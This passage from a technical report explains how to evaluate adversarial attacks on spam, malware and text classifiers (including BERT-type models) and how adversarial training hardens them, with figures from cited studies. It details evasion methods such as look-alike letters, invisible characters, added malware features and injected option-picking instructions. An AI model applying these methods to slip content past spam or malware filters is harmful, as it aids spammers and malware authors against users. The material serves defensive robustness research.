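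Evaluations need a separate curve showing attack success at different query budgets. TextFooler's success on Yelp reviews rose from 32% with 200 queries to 80% with 600. The same budget also limits an attack more on long texts than on short ones. With 100 queries per review, the attack in *PivotAttack* fooled one model on 12.9% of Yelp reviews and 51.5% of much shorter film reviews.

A tester who uses several attacks has to combine the results input by input. If one attack fools the classifier on files 1 to 5 out of ten and another fools it on files 4 to 8, each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on eight files.

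### Attacks that are too weak

A low attack success rate may mean that the classifier is robust or that the attack is poor. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives several checks for telling which. Doubling the number of search steps should not raise the success rate, since a rise means that the search had stopped too early. A larger perturbation budget should never lower the success rate. With no limit on the perturbation, an attack should always succeed, because it could replace the whole input with a harmless one.

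That last check needs adapting for the data in this report. If an attacker can only add features to an app, even a perfect search may never reach 100% success, so a curve that levels off below that doesn't necessarily mean the attack is faulty. The tester can temporarily lift the restriction to see whether the search works. Running the attack on an undefended classifier also helps, because an attack that fails there is probably broken.

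Hummel and colleagues' text experiment, in which fixed edits turned no spam message into an accepted one, would not pass these checks because it had no search to lengthen and no budget to raise. The model had missed one of the displayed spam messages from the start, and swapping digits for letters raised that message's spam probability from near 0 to near 1. By the order of work above, the message shouldn't have been in the attack test. Hummel and colleagues call the experiment a controlled robustness evaluation and warn against reading it as proof that such models are robust.

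Salman and colleagues' results for their own BERT spam filter, also for text messages, suggest that Hummel and colleagues could have found a larger drop with different edits. The filter caught 99.0% of unaltered spam, 94.1% with added spaces and 96.4% with substitutions such as "0" for "o", edits much like those Hummel and colleagues tried. It caught only 41.3% with look-alike letters from other alphabets. A test with only spaces and digits would have made this filter look nearly immune. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, by Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), adds that small search budgets can make models seem more robust than they are.

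### Attacks that ignore the defence

An attack designed for an ordinary classifier may fail against a defended one only because nobody adapted it to the defence. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask testers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works and builds an attack for it, which they call an adaptive attack. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks defeated ten detection methods in early work, seven of nine defences accepted at a 2018 conference, and all thirteen defences in a later study.

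When a spelling corrector runs before a spam filter, an adaptive attacker searches for misspellings that the corrector leaves alone or changes to the wrong word. Every query should go through both the corrector and the classifier. The corrector has no useful gradient, but a white-box attacker can run it normally to compute the output and treat it as if it left the text unchanged when computing the gradient.

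When a weaker attacker does better than a stronger one, it is often a sign that the attack was not adapted to the defence. An attacker with access to the parameters can do anything that an attacker without it can do, so the white-box success rate should be at least as high. If an attack that uses only the classifier's labels succeeds more often than the white-box attack, or if examples made on an undefended copy do, the defence is probably hiding the gradient without removing the adversarial examples.

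Testers of image classifiers often use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes as a response to the 2019 advice. These attacks change pixel values by fractional amounts, so testers of classifiers that take text or yes/no features have to assemble a varied set of attacks and adapt each one.

### Extreme confidence that looks like robustness

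A classifier can also defeat an attack by accident, through the size of its probabilities. Attacks such as TextFooler, which rank words by how far the probability falls without them, have nothing to rank if it hardly moves. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, produced this effect on purpose by dividing a model's raw scores by a number T, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. For the toy spam filter this gives

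p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s/T))

The probability is above 0.5 whenever the score s is above 0, whatever the temperature, so changing the temperature doesn't change any message's label. The message "free free prize" scores 4.0. Deleting one "free" lowers the score to 2.0, and deleting "prize" lowers it to 2.5. At T = 1 the three probabilities are 0.98, 0.88 and 0.92, so the attack deletes "free" first. At T = 0.01 all three round to 1, so the attack has no basis for choosing a word. A very high temperature also hides the differences, by pushing every probability towards 0.5.

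Raina and colleagues tested this on DeBERTa, a language model fine-tuned to classify film reviews, with a clean accuracy of 88.96%. The table shows its accuracy under four attacks:

| | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.39% | 17.82% | 20.42% | 20.11% |
| Same model made overconfident | 37.71% | 54.35% | 59.29% | 65.60% |
| Overconfident model, after temperature scaling by the attacker | 31.39% | 17.82% | 20.45% | 21.64% |

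For the last row, they took a copy of the overconfident model and chose the temperature at which its probabilities best fitted the correct labels on a separate set of reviews. They ran the attacks on that copy, then gave the resulting texts to the unmodified overconfident model. Under DeepWordBug, the overconfident model seems to close 66% of the gap, but after temperature scaling it closes only 2%. The remaining 2% is noise in the search, since the models in all three rows agree on the label of every text.

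An underconfident version of the classifier was harder to expose as vulnerable. Its accuracy under DeepWordBug was 32.18%. Fitting the temperature to the labels lowered this only to 31.52%, but searching for the temperature at which the attack did the most damage lowered it to 21.98%.

Overconfidence can make a model look more robust than it is, even when nobody intends it. Raina and colleagues tried an adversarial training method that rescales the gradients during training, and the resulting model was 99.97% confident on average. Its accuracy under the DeepWordBug attack was 66.73%, but only 22.89% with temperature scaling. They recommend temperature scaling in every robustness test. It requires the model's raw scores, which a defender has. An attack that uses only labels is a useful second check because it doesn't depend on the model's confidence.

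### No random baseline

A complicated attack may succeed because its perturbation set is permissive, as in the network traffic comparison described earlier, where random changes did as well as particle swarm optimisation. The tester can check this by choosing changes at random from the same set, with the same number of queries. In tests on Android malware, McFadden and colleagues found that random choices did about as well as two published attacks.

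Comparing the main attack with random changes also helps when the attack's success rate is low. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random changes on each of about a hundred inputs. If this finds adversarial examples that the main attack missed, the attack needs to be improved. Random testing can't replace the attack, though. A system that fails on one input in a billion has less than a 0.1% chance of failing in a million random trials, while an attacker who searches deliberately may find the failure quickly.

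### Test data older than the training data

Malware and harmless software both change over time, so a deployed detector gets worse. Splitting a dataset at random hides this decline, because the detector trains on some files that are newer than those it is tested on. *TESSERACT* (2018) sets three rules for malware tests: all training files must be older than all test files, the malware and harmless files must come from the same period, and the share of malware in the test must be realistic, since too high a share inflates the results. The extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), warns that mismatched periods can create spurious correlations. A detector may then score well by learning which year a file comes from.

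The error shows up as a drop in performance when the tester sorts the files by date and trains only on the earlier ones. A single dated split isn't enough, though. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) found that the same detection method can look significantly better or worse depending on where the split falls. It calls this temporal luck and recommends averaging over several successive periods.

Testing a detector on old malware also overstates its performance under attack. The attack by McFadden and colleagues succeeded on 70.0% of malware from the year the detectors were trained on, and on 78.7%, 89.4% and 95.4% of malware from one, two and three years later.

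Overlap between training and test data is a related problem. For adversarial training, Salman and colleagues describe altering spam from the test set and adding it to the training data. Unless they removed the originals from the test set, the hardened filter was trained on close copies of some test messages, which would make it look more robust than it is.

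## Running adversarial training

A tester who has measured how much damage an attack does can try to repair it with adversarial training. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) set out the standard form of the method for images, but the formula suits any data for which the tester has defined a perturbation set:

minimise over w the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in Δ(x) of L(w, x′, y) ]

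Here w stands for all the classifier's parameters, x for a training input, y for its true label and L for the loss. The inner maximisation, in brackets, is a search for the allowed version of x with the highest loss. The outer minimisation is a search for the parameters that make these worst-case losses as small as possible on average. Unlike most of the attacks described earlier, the inner maximisation doesn't require the predicted label to flip, so it has a solution for every input, even one that no attack can push across the threshold.

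Training on the current worst versions of the inputs can help even though changing the parameters also changes which versions are the worst. Danskin's theorem, from optimisation, shows that if the loss changes smoothly with the parameters, the gradient computed at the worst version of an input gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem needs smoothness only in the parameters, so the inputs can be words or bits. It doesn't strictly cover networks whose loss has kinks, or attacks that only approximate the maximum, but the worst-case loss still fell consistently in the 2017 image experiments.

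### One training step

A single step of adversarial training works as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled inputs, for example 16 files.
2. Run the inner maximisation on each harmful input, against the classifier as it stands at that moment.
3. Give each altered version the label of the input it came from. This is correct only if the perturbation set preserves the true label.
4. Compute a mixed loss, which is the loss on the original inputs plus λ times the loss on the altered versions. The number λ sets how much the altered versions count.
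5. Compute the gradient of the mixed loss with respect to the parameters, and move the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers it.

The five-feature linear detector from the section on binary data makes this concrete. Its weights are +2, +1, −1.5, −1 and −0.5, its bias is −0.5, and it labels an app as malware at a score of 0 or more. Suppose that the attacker may add up to three features and that the batch holds a malicious app with features 1 and 2 and a harmless app with features 3 and 4. The inner maximisation adds features 3, 4 and 5 to the malicious app, which lowers its score from 2.5 to −0.5. The losses are 0.08 for the original malicious app, 0.97 for the altered version and 0.05 for the harmless app. With λ = 1 and a step size of 0.5, one update gives:

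| | Before the step | After the step |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of features 1 and 2 | 2, 1 | 2.35, 1.35 |
| Weights of features 3, 4 and 5 | −1.5, −1, −0.5 | −1.21, −0.71, −0.19 |
| Bias | −0.5 | −0.17 |
| Score of the malicious app | 2.5 | 3.52 |
| Score of the malicious app with three additions | −0.5 | 1.41 |
| Score of the harmless app | −3.0 | −2.10 |

The detector now catches the altered app. Ordinary training on the same two apps would have left the altered app's score at −0.46. The unaltered malicious app lacks features 3 to 5, so its loss doesn't affect their weights, and the harmless app pushes the weights of features 3 and 4 further below zero. A drawback of adversarial training is that it moved the harmless app closer to the threshold.

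For a linear classifier and additions only, the inner maximisation has an exact solution:

worst-case score = clean score − sum of the k largest |wᵢ| among features that the app lacks and whose weights are negative

A feature with a negative weight counts as evidence that an input is harmless, and an attacker can fake that evidence by adding the feature. Adversarial training therefore shrinks these weights until the extra false alarms outweigh the gain. It shrinks the largest ones most, because an attacker who can add k features uses those first, so it tends to spread the evidence over more features.

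### Once, in rounds or in every batch

The step above generates new examples for every batch. According to Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, this takes 8 to 10 times the computing resources of normal training. They describe a compromise that uses less computation, adversarial fine-tuning, which trains normally for some epochs (passes through the training data) and on adversarial examples for the rest.

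The form of adversarial training that takes the least compute is to attack the training set once, add the results and retrain. This works with any classifier, including a random forest, which combines many decision trees and has no gradient. But retraining changes the decision boundary, and examples made against the old one may not reveal the new one's weak points. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, consider a single round too little for significant robustness.

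They propose repeating it. In each round, their method trains the classifier, attacks every malicious training input and adds the new adversarial examples to the training set. It stops when the attack produces nothing that the set doesn't already contain, which took between 5 and 20 rounds in their experiments. It also comes with a guarantee. When the method stops, the training set contains the attacker's best response to the final classifier for every malicious input. The training loss includes the losses on all of these responses, and on other examples as well, so

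lowest possible loss under attack ≤ loss under attack of the final classifier ≤ training loss of the final classifier

Lowering the training loss therefore lowers an upper limit on the damage an attacker can do to the training inputs. The guarantee holds only if the attack used in training finds the attacker's best response. With a weaker search, a real attacker may do better, though running the search from many random starting points makes this less likely. The guarantee also no longer holds if the trainer deletes or down-weights some of the added examples to restore the balance between malicious and harmless data, or generates examples in every batch and discards the originals.

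For linear classifiers with yes/no features, Li and Vorobeychik also solve the whole problem exactly, as a mixed-integer linear program (an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers). The variables include the classifier's weights and yes/no variables that select the attack each attacker would make in response. Listing all possible attacks is impractical, so the method starts with a few random ones, solves the program, adds the best attacks against that solution and repeats until no new ones appear. They limit the number of attackers by grouping the malicious inputs into 100 clusters.

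In tests on spam and handwritten digits, the exact method clearly outperformed several alternatives, including a linear classifier with a penalty on its largest weight. That penalty limits how far changing one feature can move the score, but it doesn't account for which features an attacker would change. Retraining in rounds does nearly as well as the exact method and handles thousands of features instead of dozens. The exact method is therefore mainly useful for checking, on a small version of a problem, how much worse retraining performs.

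Generating adversarial examples in every batch targets the classifier's current weaknesses, but it needs a fast attack. Searches over words or features usually handle one input at a time. The probabilistic method of Xu and colleagues can process a whole batch at once because it follows a gradient over the probabilities of changes. Xu and colleagues use it in min-max training of classifiers on categorical data, and adjust the penalty on the number of changes during training.

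### Training text classifiers in embedding space

For text, the fastest inner maximisation doesn't search for words at all. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, apply a single gradient step to the embeddings of the whole text:

r = ε · g / ‖g‖

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings, ‖g‖ is its length, and ε is the length of the step. If a text had one embedding of two numbers, with gradient (3, 4) and ε = 0.5, the step would be (0.3, 0.4). Training then minimises the ordinary loss plus the loss on the shifted embeddings. Training could also make all the embeddings so large that a shift of length 0.5 hardly matters, so Miyato and colleagues rescale them to a fixed average and spread.

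They also tried virtual adversarial training, a variant that needs no labels. It looks for the shift that changes the classifier's output most, and trains the classifier to give the same output with and without that shift. This let them use 50,000 unlabelled film reviews alongside 25,000 labelled ones, and lowered the error rate on new reviews from 7.39% to 5.91%. Every adversarial variant did better than random shifts of the same kind, which, like random noise in images, barely change the loss.

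Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, take several smaller steps, a procedure called projected gradient descent:

δₜ₊₁ = Π(δₜ + α · g / ‖g‖)

Here δₜ is the shift after t steps, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which scales any shift longer than ε back to length ε. Suppose ε = 0.5, the current shift is (0.3, 0.4), and a step of 0.2 in the direction (1, 0) changes it to (0.5, 0.4). This new shift has length 0.64, so the projection scales it back to (0.39, 0.31).

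With K steps, this needs K passes through the network for each batch. But each pass can also produce the gradient for the parameters with almost no extra computation. FreeLB averages these K gradients and updates the parameters once, which is like training on a batch K times as large. Standard projected-gradient training updates the parameters using only the last shift. Zhu and colleagues add that a network with dropout must switch off the same units in all K passes, because otherwise each step attacks a slightly different network.

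On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, FreeLB raised BERT's score from 78.3 to 79.4 and the larger RoBERTa's from 88.5 to 88.8. For images, however, adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs, by as much as 10 to 15 percentage points in the studies that Zhu and colleagues cite.

Neither method was designed as a defence. The shifted embeddings almost never match a real word, as with the gradient in Papernot and colleagues' attack, so they correspond to no sentence that anyone could send. Miyato and colleagues note this and add that an attacker presumably can't access the embedding layer, so they propose the method only to make the classifier more accurate.

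Zhu and colleagues argue that an attacker in embedding space is strictly stronger than one who edits text, because it can make changes that text doesn't allow. This is true only for edits within distance ε. Embedding training moves every token slightly, while a word substitution moves a few tokens a long way, possibly far outside the region that training covered. Replacing "free" with a misspelling that the dictionary lacks is an extreme case.

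The size of the region therefore matters. The three steps of 0.025 in one of the usual FreeLB settings can move the shift by only 0.075. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021) compared defences against word substitution and found that more steps and a larger region improved FreeLB's accuracy on both clean and attacked texts. This version outperformed defences proposed years after the original. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) still uses the original settings for its FreeLB baseline, with three steps and ε between 0.15 and 0.6. Anyone comparing a new defence with FreeLB should therefore check whether a stronger setting was available.

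### Training on binary features

For yes/no features, the inner maximisation can be restricted to legal inputs. In *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018) represented Windows programs by 22,761 features, each recording whether a program uses a particular system function. The attacker could add features but not remove them. In each training batch, the researchers replaced every malicious vector with an altered version and left the harmless vectors alone, because developers of harmless software have no reason to get it flagged as malware.

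They compared four methods for the inner maximisation, each with 50 steps:

- Fixed rounding (dFGSM) raises or lowers every feature by 0.02 per step, following the sign of its gradient and staying between 0 and 1. At the end it rounds each value up if it exceeds a fixed threshold.
- Random rounding (rFGSM) does the same but draws a new threshold between 0 and 1 for each feature, so a feature that has reached 0.3 becomes 1 with a probability of 30%.
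- Many bits per step (BGA) switches on every absent feature whose slope is at least ‖g‖/√m, where m is the number of features. With four features and slopes of 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 and 0, this limit is 0.50, so it switches on the first two.
- One bit per step (BCA) switches on the feature with the steepest slope, so it adds at most 50 features.

The two rounding methods use their final vector if its loss is higher than the original's. The other two each keep the highest-loss vector they visited.

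Al-Dujaili and colleagues trained a network with each method, and another with the attack of Grosse and colleagues, on a collection of 19,000 malicious and 19,000 harmless programs, of which they kept a fifth for testing. The table shows the share of malicious test files that got past each network, including those it missed without any attack:

| Training method | No attack | Fixed rounding | Random rounding | Many bits | One bit | Grosse and colleagues' attack |
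|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 8.1% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 41.7% | 99.7% |
| Fixed rounding | 6.4% | 6.4% | 21.1% | 7.3% | 27.4% | 99.2% |
| Random rounding | 5.7% | 7.0% | 5.9% | 5.9% | 6.8% | 35.0% |
| Many bits | 7.6% | 39.6% | 17.8% | 7.6% | 10.9% | 68.4% |
| One bit | 7.6% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 91.8% | 7.9% | 98.6% |
| Grosse and colleagues' attack | 14.0% | 69.3% | 69.3% | 37.5% | 14.1% | 15.6% |

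Each network withstood the attack it trained on, but that is little evidence that it would withstand others. The network trained on the attack that changes one bit per step missed 7.9% of malware under that attack and 99.5% under the rounding attacks. The one-bit attack was also by far the weakest against the ordinary network, so training on it gave little protection against stronger attacks. Even the network trained with fixed rounding, which completely resisted the attack it trained on, missed 99.2% under Grosse and colleagues' attack.

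Random rounding did best, closing 71% of the gap on Grosse and colleagues' attack, which was not used to train this network. Al-Dujaili and colleagues attribute the result to the variety of training examples. They counted the distinct malicious vectors used to train each network and found that random rounding produced four times as many as ordinary training, while changing one bit per step produced no more. A trainer can compute this count during training, before attacking the finished network.

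Random rounding lowered overall accuracy only from 91.9% to 91.3%, but it raised the false alarm rate from 8.2% to 11.8%, or 3,600 more false alarms per 100,000 harmless programs. Both false alarm rates are too high for practical use, and a fairer comparison would set every network's threshold to give the same false alarm rate. The attacks also changed only vectors, so they didn't test the assumption behind the perturbation set that adding a system function never breaks a program.

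### Realistic or cheap examples

Generating examples that obey all the rules of the problem space takes time, so Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether training on faster-to-generate examples that break the rules can protect against attacks that obey them. They got a different result on each of three tasks.

For text, they fine-tuned DistilBERT for one normal epoch followed by four epochs of adversarial examples. The cheap examples were the typos of DeepWordBug, and the realistic ones were TextFooler's synonym swaps, which take almost five times as long to generate. The table shows accuracy when TextFooler attacks the trained classifiers:

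| Task | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Ordinary training | Trained on typos | Trained on TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 83.68% | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% |
| Offensive tweets | 81.04% | 11.56% | 19.20% | 43.21% |
| News topics | 89.60% | 16.07% | 17.29% | 26.14% |

Training on typos closed 2% to 11% of the gap, and training on TextFooler's own examples closed 14% to 46%. Training on typos for up to 20 epochs instead of five didn't help. Training on TextFooler's examples protected about as well against PWWS, which wasn't used in training, as against TextFooler. But both attacks swap synonyms, so this is a weak test of transfer.

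The labels "realistic" and "unrealistic" are debatable here. A spelling and grammar checker filtered out 87.4% of the successful typo examples and only 7.31% of TextFooler's, but readers in Hauser and colleagues' study found that most of TextFooler's swaps changed the meaning. Typos are also a realistic attack on a spam filter. The experiment shows that training on one kind of change gives limited protection against another, whichever is more natural.

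The second task was to detect botnet traffic, which comes from networks of hijacked computers. The realistic attack, FENCE, keeps related features consistent. For example, the number of bytes still equals the number of connections times the bytes per connection. The attack that takes less computation, projected gradient descent, ignores these relationships and broke them in every example. Training with either attack still raised accuracy against FENCE to 100% on all three types of botnet traffic, from 0%, 70.84% and 84.85%.

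Training on the examples that took less compute to generate also reduced performance on clean data less. On one type of traffic, the ordinary detector had a ROC AUC, the probability that it ranks a random botnet connection above a random normal one, of 79.96%. Training with the lower-compute attack reduced this to 78.75%, and training with FENCE reduced it to 71.91%. But on another type, the ordinary detector's ROC AUC was only 63.52%, not far above guessing, so a perfect score under attack doesn't make it a useful detector. The results don't include false alarm rates, which would show whether the trained detectors just flag more traffic.

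The third task was to detect Windows malware with a random forest. The realistic attack, AIMED, modifies actual files and runs them in a sandbox to check that they still work. It took 45.3 seconds per example, against 0.002 seconds for projected gradient descent, so generating 1,500 training examples took about 19 hours instead of three seconds. Retraining on AIMED examples raised accuracy under AIMED from 76.25% to 95.24%, while retraining on gradient examples raised it only to 76.83%. Retraining on examples from a third attack, which obeyed some of the rules for valid feature vectors but produced no real files, left accuracy at 75.75%. Using 6,000 of the quickly generated examples instead of 1,500 made no difference.

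Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the three outcomes by the direction and size of the changes. In the botnet data, both attacks shifted inputs in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.88 to 0.97, and both changed the number of bytes sent from a particular port far more than any other feature. In the malware data, the cosine similarity was only 0.39, and AIMED moved files much further from their originals. The random forest has no gradient, so the gradient examples came from a separate neural network, which may also have made them less useful.

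A tester can check this before choosing a method by collecting a small set of realistic examples, perhaps from past attacks, and comparing the features they change with those the low-compute attack changes. A short trial run also helps, since Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that low-compute examples that don't help in small numbers won't help in large ones.

### When the attack finds nothing to train on

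Realistic attacks can also fail to supply enough examples. *Phantomware* gives a short proof. The versions of a malware file that still work as malware form a limited, discrete set, so the detector may catch all of them. No attack can then produce an adversarial example from that file. Even when some working versions evade the detector, no fixed number of search steps guarantees that an attack will find one for every file and every detector.

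To see how often this happens, the same work ran 11 attacks against MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes, using five files from each of 57 malware families. The attacks produced 4,336 evasive versions of the 285 files, but one attack accounted for 2,443 of them. The other ten each failed on 44% to 99% of the files. Only 1.7% of the files resisted all 11 attacks.

The proof is less discouraging for a defender than it sounds, because the detector is already robust on any file that has no evasive version. The min-max formula also doesn't need evasive versions, since the inner maximisation can return the working version with the highest loss even if the detector still catches it. The shortage of evasive versions affects methods that collect only successful evasions, and families with very few known files, where each file offers little variety.

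In the experiments, the variety of training examples mattered more than their number. For one malware family, MalConv detected one of ten new files. Fine-tuning it on five examples from one attack raised this to all ten, while fine-tuning on 49 examples from another attack raised it only to four. Ten files is a small sample, but the second attack's examples also lay close together in the network's embedding space, which supports the explanation that variety made the difference.

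*Phantomware* avoids the search by creating embeddings directly, much as FreeLB does for text. It shifts the embedding of a harmless program by a random amount in the direction that separates malware from harmless programs, labels the result as malware, and retrains only the network's final layer. The method needs only one malware file to start, and generation took about six minutes per family, compared with 655 minutes for all 11 attacks. With 50 such embeddings per family, detection of the newest files rose from 510 to 558 out of 570. The false alarm rate also rose, from under 1% to between 1% and 8%, depending on the family. Some of the gain may therefore come from the network flagging more files of both kinds, which lowering the original threshold would also achieve.

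### The share of adversarial data, its strength and when to stop

The share of adversarial data in training affects both robustness and false alarms. Altered malware looks more like harmless software, so training on too much of it teaches a detector to treat harmless features as suspicious. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) describes an earlier study in which adding more than 100 adversarial examples made the network more vulnerable. Too little adversarial data has hardly any effect. *Comprehensive Survey on Adversarial Examples in Cybersecurity* (2024) recounts an early Android experiment in which adding adversarial examples reduced the misclassification rate only from 73% to 67%. No share suits every classifier, so a trainer has to try several and compare their accuracy under attack, at a fixed false alarm rate, on validation data (labelled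 inputs kept out of training).

The training attack should be at least as strong as the one the defender expects. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) trained detectors with a small and a large limit on the size of changes and attacked them at both limits. The detectors became robust mostly to changes near the limit used in training. Li and Vorobeychik's retraining tolerated several wrong assumptions about the attacker, but they too consider wrong assumptions a challenge for all methods of this kind. McFadden and colleagues found that variety also helps. Examples that their attacker generated while it was still learning protected better against an unseen attack than examples from an attack that optimised each file separately.

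Very strong examples can lower clean accuracy. In their botnet experiment, Dyrmishi and colleagues stopped each gradient search as soon as the label flipped, which keeps the examples close to the decision boundary and limits the drop in accuracy. This departs from the min-max formula, which uses the examples with the highest loss, so anyone who stops early should check that the model also withstands longer searches. These choices also interact. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (2024) criticises earlier studies for varying the realism or confidence of the examples in isolation, and proposes testing them together with the data, the features, the type of classifier and the training settings.

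Training for longer doesn't always help. Miyato and colleagues found that a classifier trained only on labelled data eventually overfits even the task of resisting perturbations, so it keeps improving on the training texts but gets worse on new ones. Al-Dujaili and colleagues trained for 150 epochs and kept the parameters from the point where the validation loss was lowest. A trainer can instead attack the validation data after every epoch and keep the version with the highest accuracy under attack, as long as its clean accuracy and false alarm rate are acceptable. The final test then needs inputs that weren't used to make this choice, and a longer search than the one used in training. In the botnet experiment, the attack took 5 steps during training and 100 during testing.

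## Whether adversarial training closes the gap for text classifiers

When Dyrmishi and colleagues trained text classifiers on TextFooler's adversarial examples, they closed only 14% to 46% of the gap that TextFooler had opened. In newer studies, adversarial training has closed some gaps completely, but mostly when the classifier was tested on the kinds of change it had trained on. Against other kinds, it has closed anywhere from almost none to most of the gap.

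### Spam text messages

Salman and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on a collection of 67,010 text messages from 2012 to 2024, after setting aside 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages for testing. They altered 300 of the test spam messages with nine attacks. Six attacks make visible changes, such as adding a space or replacing a word. The other three insert invisible characters, replace letters with look-alikes from other alphabets, or add control characters that reverse the order of letters on the screen.

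Attacks that use invisible characters, look-alike letters or text-reversing characters matter only if those characters reach the recipient's phone. Salman and colleagues tested this by sending ten messages of each kind to an Android phone and an iPhone, over both ordinary SMS and its internet-based successor, RCS. The invisible characters and look-alike letters arrived intact, but the sending app corrupted the reversing characters. They therefore left the reversing attack out of their threat model and kept its results only for comparison with earlier work. The test used one SIM card in one country, so other networks may treat these characters differently.

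They then hardened the filter in two ways. For full training, they altered 10% of the spam with all the attacks and added the results to the training data. For partial training, they used only inserted letters and invisible characters, which left seven held-out attacks. The table shows the share of spam that each filter caught:

| Change to the message | Ordinary training | Trained on two attacks | Trained on all attacks |
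|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 99.7% | 97.9% |
| Inserted letter (used in both) | 96.9% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Invisible characters (used in both) | 94.9% | 98.7% | 94.6% |
| Added space | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
| Deleted letter | 95.2% | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| Swapped letters | 95.9% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Digits or symbols for letters | 96.4% | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| Replaced word | 97.2% | 99.2% | 98.9% |
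| Reversed display order | 86.5% | 94.2% | 98.2% |
| Look-alike letters | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% |

Look-alike letters lowered the ordinary filter's score by 57.7 points. Partial training recovered 38.4 of those points (67%), and full training recovered all of them. On the five held-out attacks that make visible changes, partial training came within 2.3 points of full training. Salman and colleagues conclude that robustness carries over almost completely within a class of attacks and much less between classes.

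The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is weak, because the visible changes lowered the ordinary filter's performance by only 1.8 to 4.9 points, which left little gap to close. For added spaces, partial training closed only 47% of the gap. Salman and colleagues also count the reversing attack as a fairly good case of transfer, since partial training ended only 4.0 points behind full training. But it closed 62% of the gap that reversing caused, slightly less than the share it closed for look-alike letters.

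Small differences in the table may also be due to chance. Full training included invisible characters, yet detection of them fell from 94.9% to 94.6%, while partial training raised it to 98.7%. With 300 messages, one percentage point is only three messages. The number of messages is uncertain, because some published percentages, such as 84.95%, are impossible with 300.

The figures for the two hardened filters are probably too high, because the tests reused adversarial examples from before the retraining.

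The fully trained filter caught 99.5% of spam with look-alike letters but only 97.9% of unaltered spam. One likely reason is that Salman and colleagues altered only spam, so the filter could learn to treat strange characters as a sign of spam. This helps against spammers, but legitimate messages sometimes mix alphabets too, and the test included no altered legitimate messages. The false alarm rate on ordinary messages rose from 0.30% to 0.82%. If 5% of all messages are spam, about one in 18 flagged messages is legitimate before adversarial training and one in seven after it.

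### Whether test messages leaked into the training data

Salman and colleagues give two accounts of where their training examples came from. In their methods section, they write that they altered 10% of the spam in the test set. In their results sections, they write that the spam came from the training set and included none of the 300 messages used for the attacks.

If the methods section is right, the researchers altered 500 of the 5,000 test spam messages, and those 500 would include about 30 of the 300 attacked messages. In the worst case, the partially trained filter caught all 30 only because it had been trained on other altered copies of them. It would then have caught 209 of the remaining 270 messages with look-alike letters, or 77.4% instead of 79.7%. The share of the gap closed would drop from 67% to 63%, which would not change the conclusion.

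Near-copies are a larger concern. Spam campaigns send the same text with small variations, and a random split puts some versions in the training data and others in the test data. The unhardened BERT filter caught 910 of 913 scam messages from a separate collection published in 2024, which suggests that its ordinary accuracy does not depend on these near-copies. But Salman and colleagues did not alter those messages, so the result does not show whether robustness also carries over to a new collection.

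### Letting several filters vote

Salman and colleagues also combined BERT with two other filters, fastText and an LSTM (a recurrent network), and flagged a message if any of the three did. The three split text into tokens differently, so a change that fools one may not fool the others.

Without any adversarial training, this group caught 83.4% of spam with look-alike letters, more than the partially trained BERT did alone. Adding the partially trained BERT to the group raised this to 88.6%. Requiring two of the three classifiers to flag a message, instead of just one, lowered it to 48.6%. Salman and colleagues nevertheless recommend majority voting for bank alerts and login codes, where wrongly blocking a message does the most harm.

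When one vote is enough to flag a message, the group also raises every false alarm that any member raises. The group's false alarm rate was 2.94%, ten times that of the ordinary BERT filter. If 5% of messages are spam, more than a third of the flagged messages would be legitimate. A fair comparison would set the hardened BERT's threshold to give the same false alarm rate as the group's.

The reported false alarm rates for larger groups of filters contain an error. Salman and colleagues report 11.36% for a vote among seven filters, but the seven individual rates add up to only 6.38%. The vote can raise a false alarm only when at least one filter does, so its rate can't exceed that sum. Anyone considering such a vote should measure its false alarm rate again.

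Full training caught more of the look-alike spam than the vote did and raised fewer false alarms. The vote is mainly useful against changes the trainer hasn't thought of. Cleaning up characters before classification, which a later section covers, is another way to deal with look-alikes.

### Altered characters that give no hint of the label

A spam filter can treat an odd character as evidence of spam. Khan and P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, tested a case where this shortcut doesn't work, because they applied the same edits to all 566 test items, whatever the correct answer was. They attacked Laya, an open model that reads a text and a question and picks one of several named options, such as whether a customer's message is positive, neutral or negative.

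They sorted their attacks into families and trained the model on four of them: instructions to pick a particular option, bare mentions of an option's name, character noise, and irrelevant padding. To separate the effect of the attacks from that of extra training, they compared this model with a control trained on the same number of unaltered texts.

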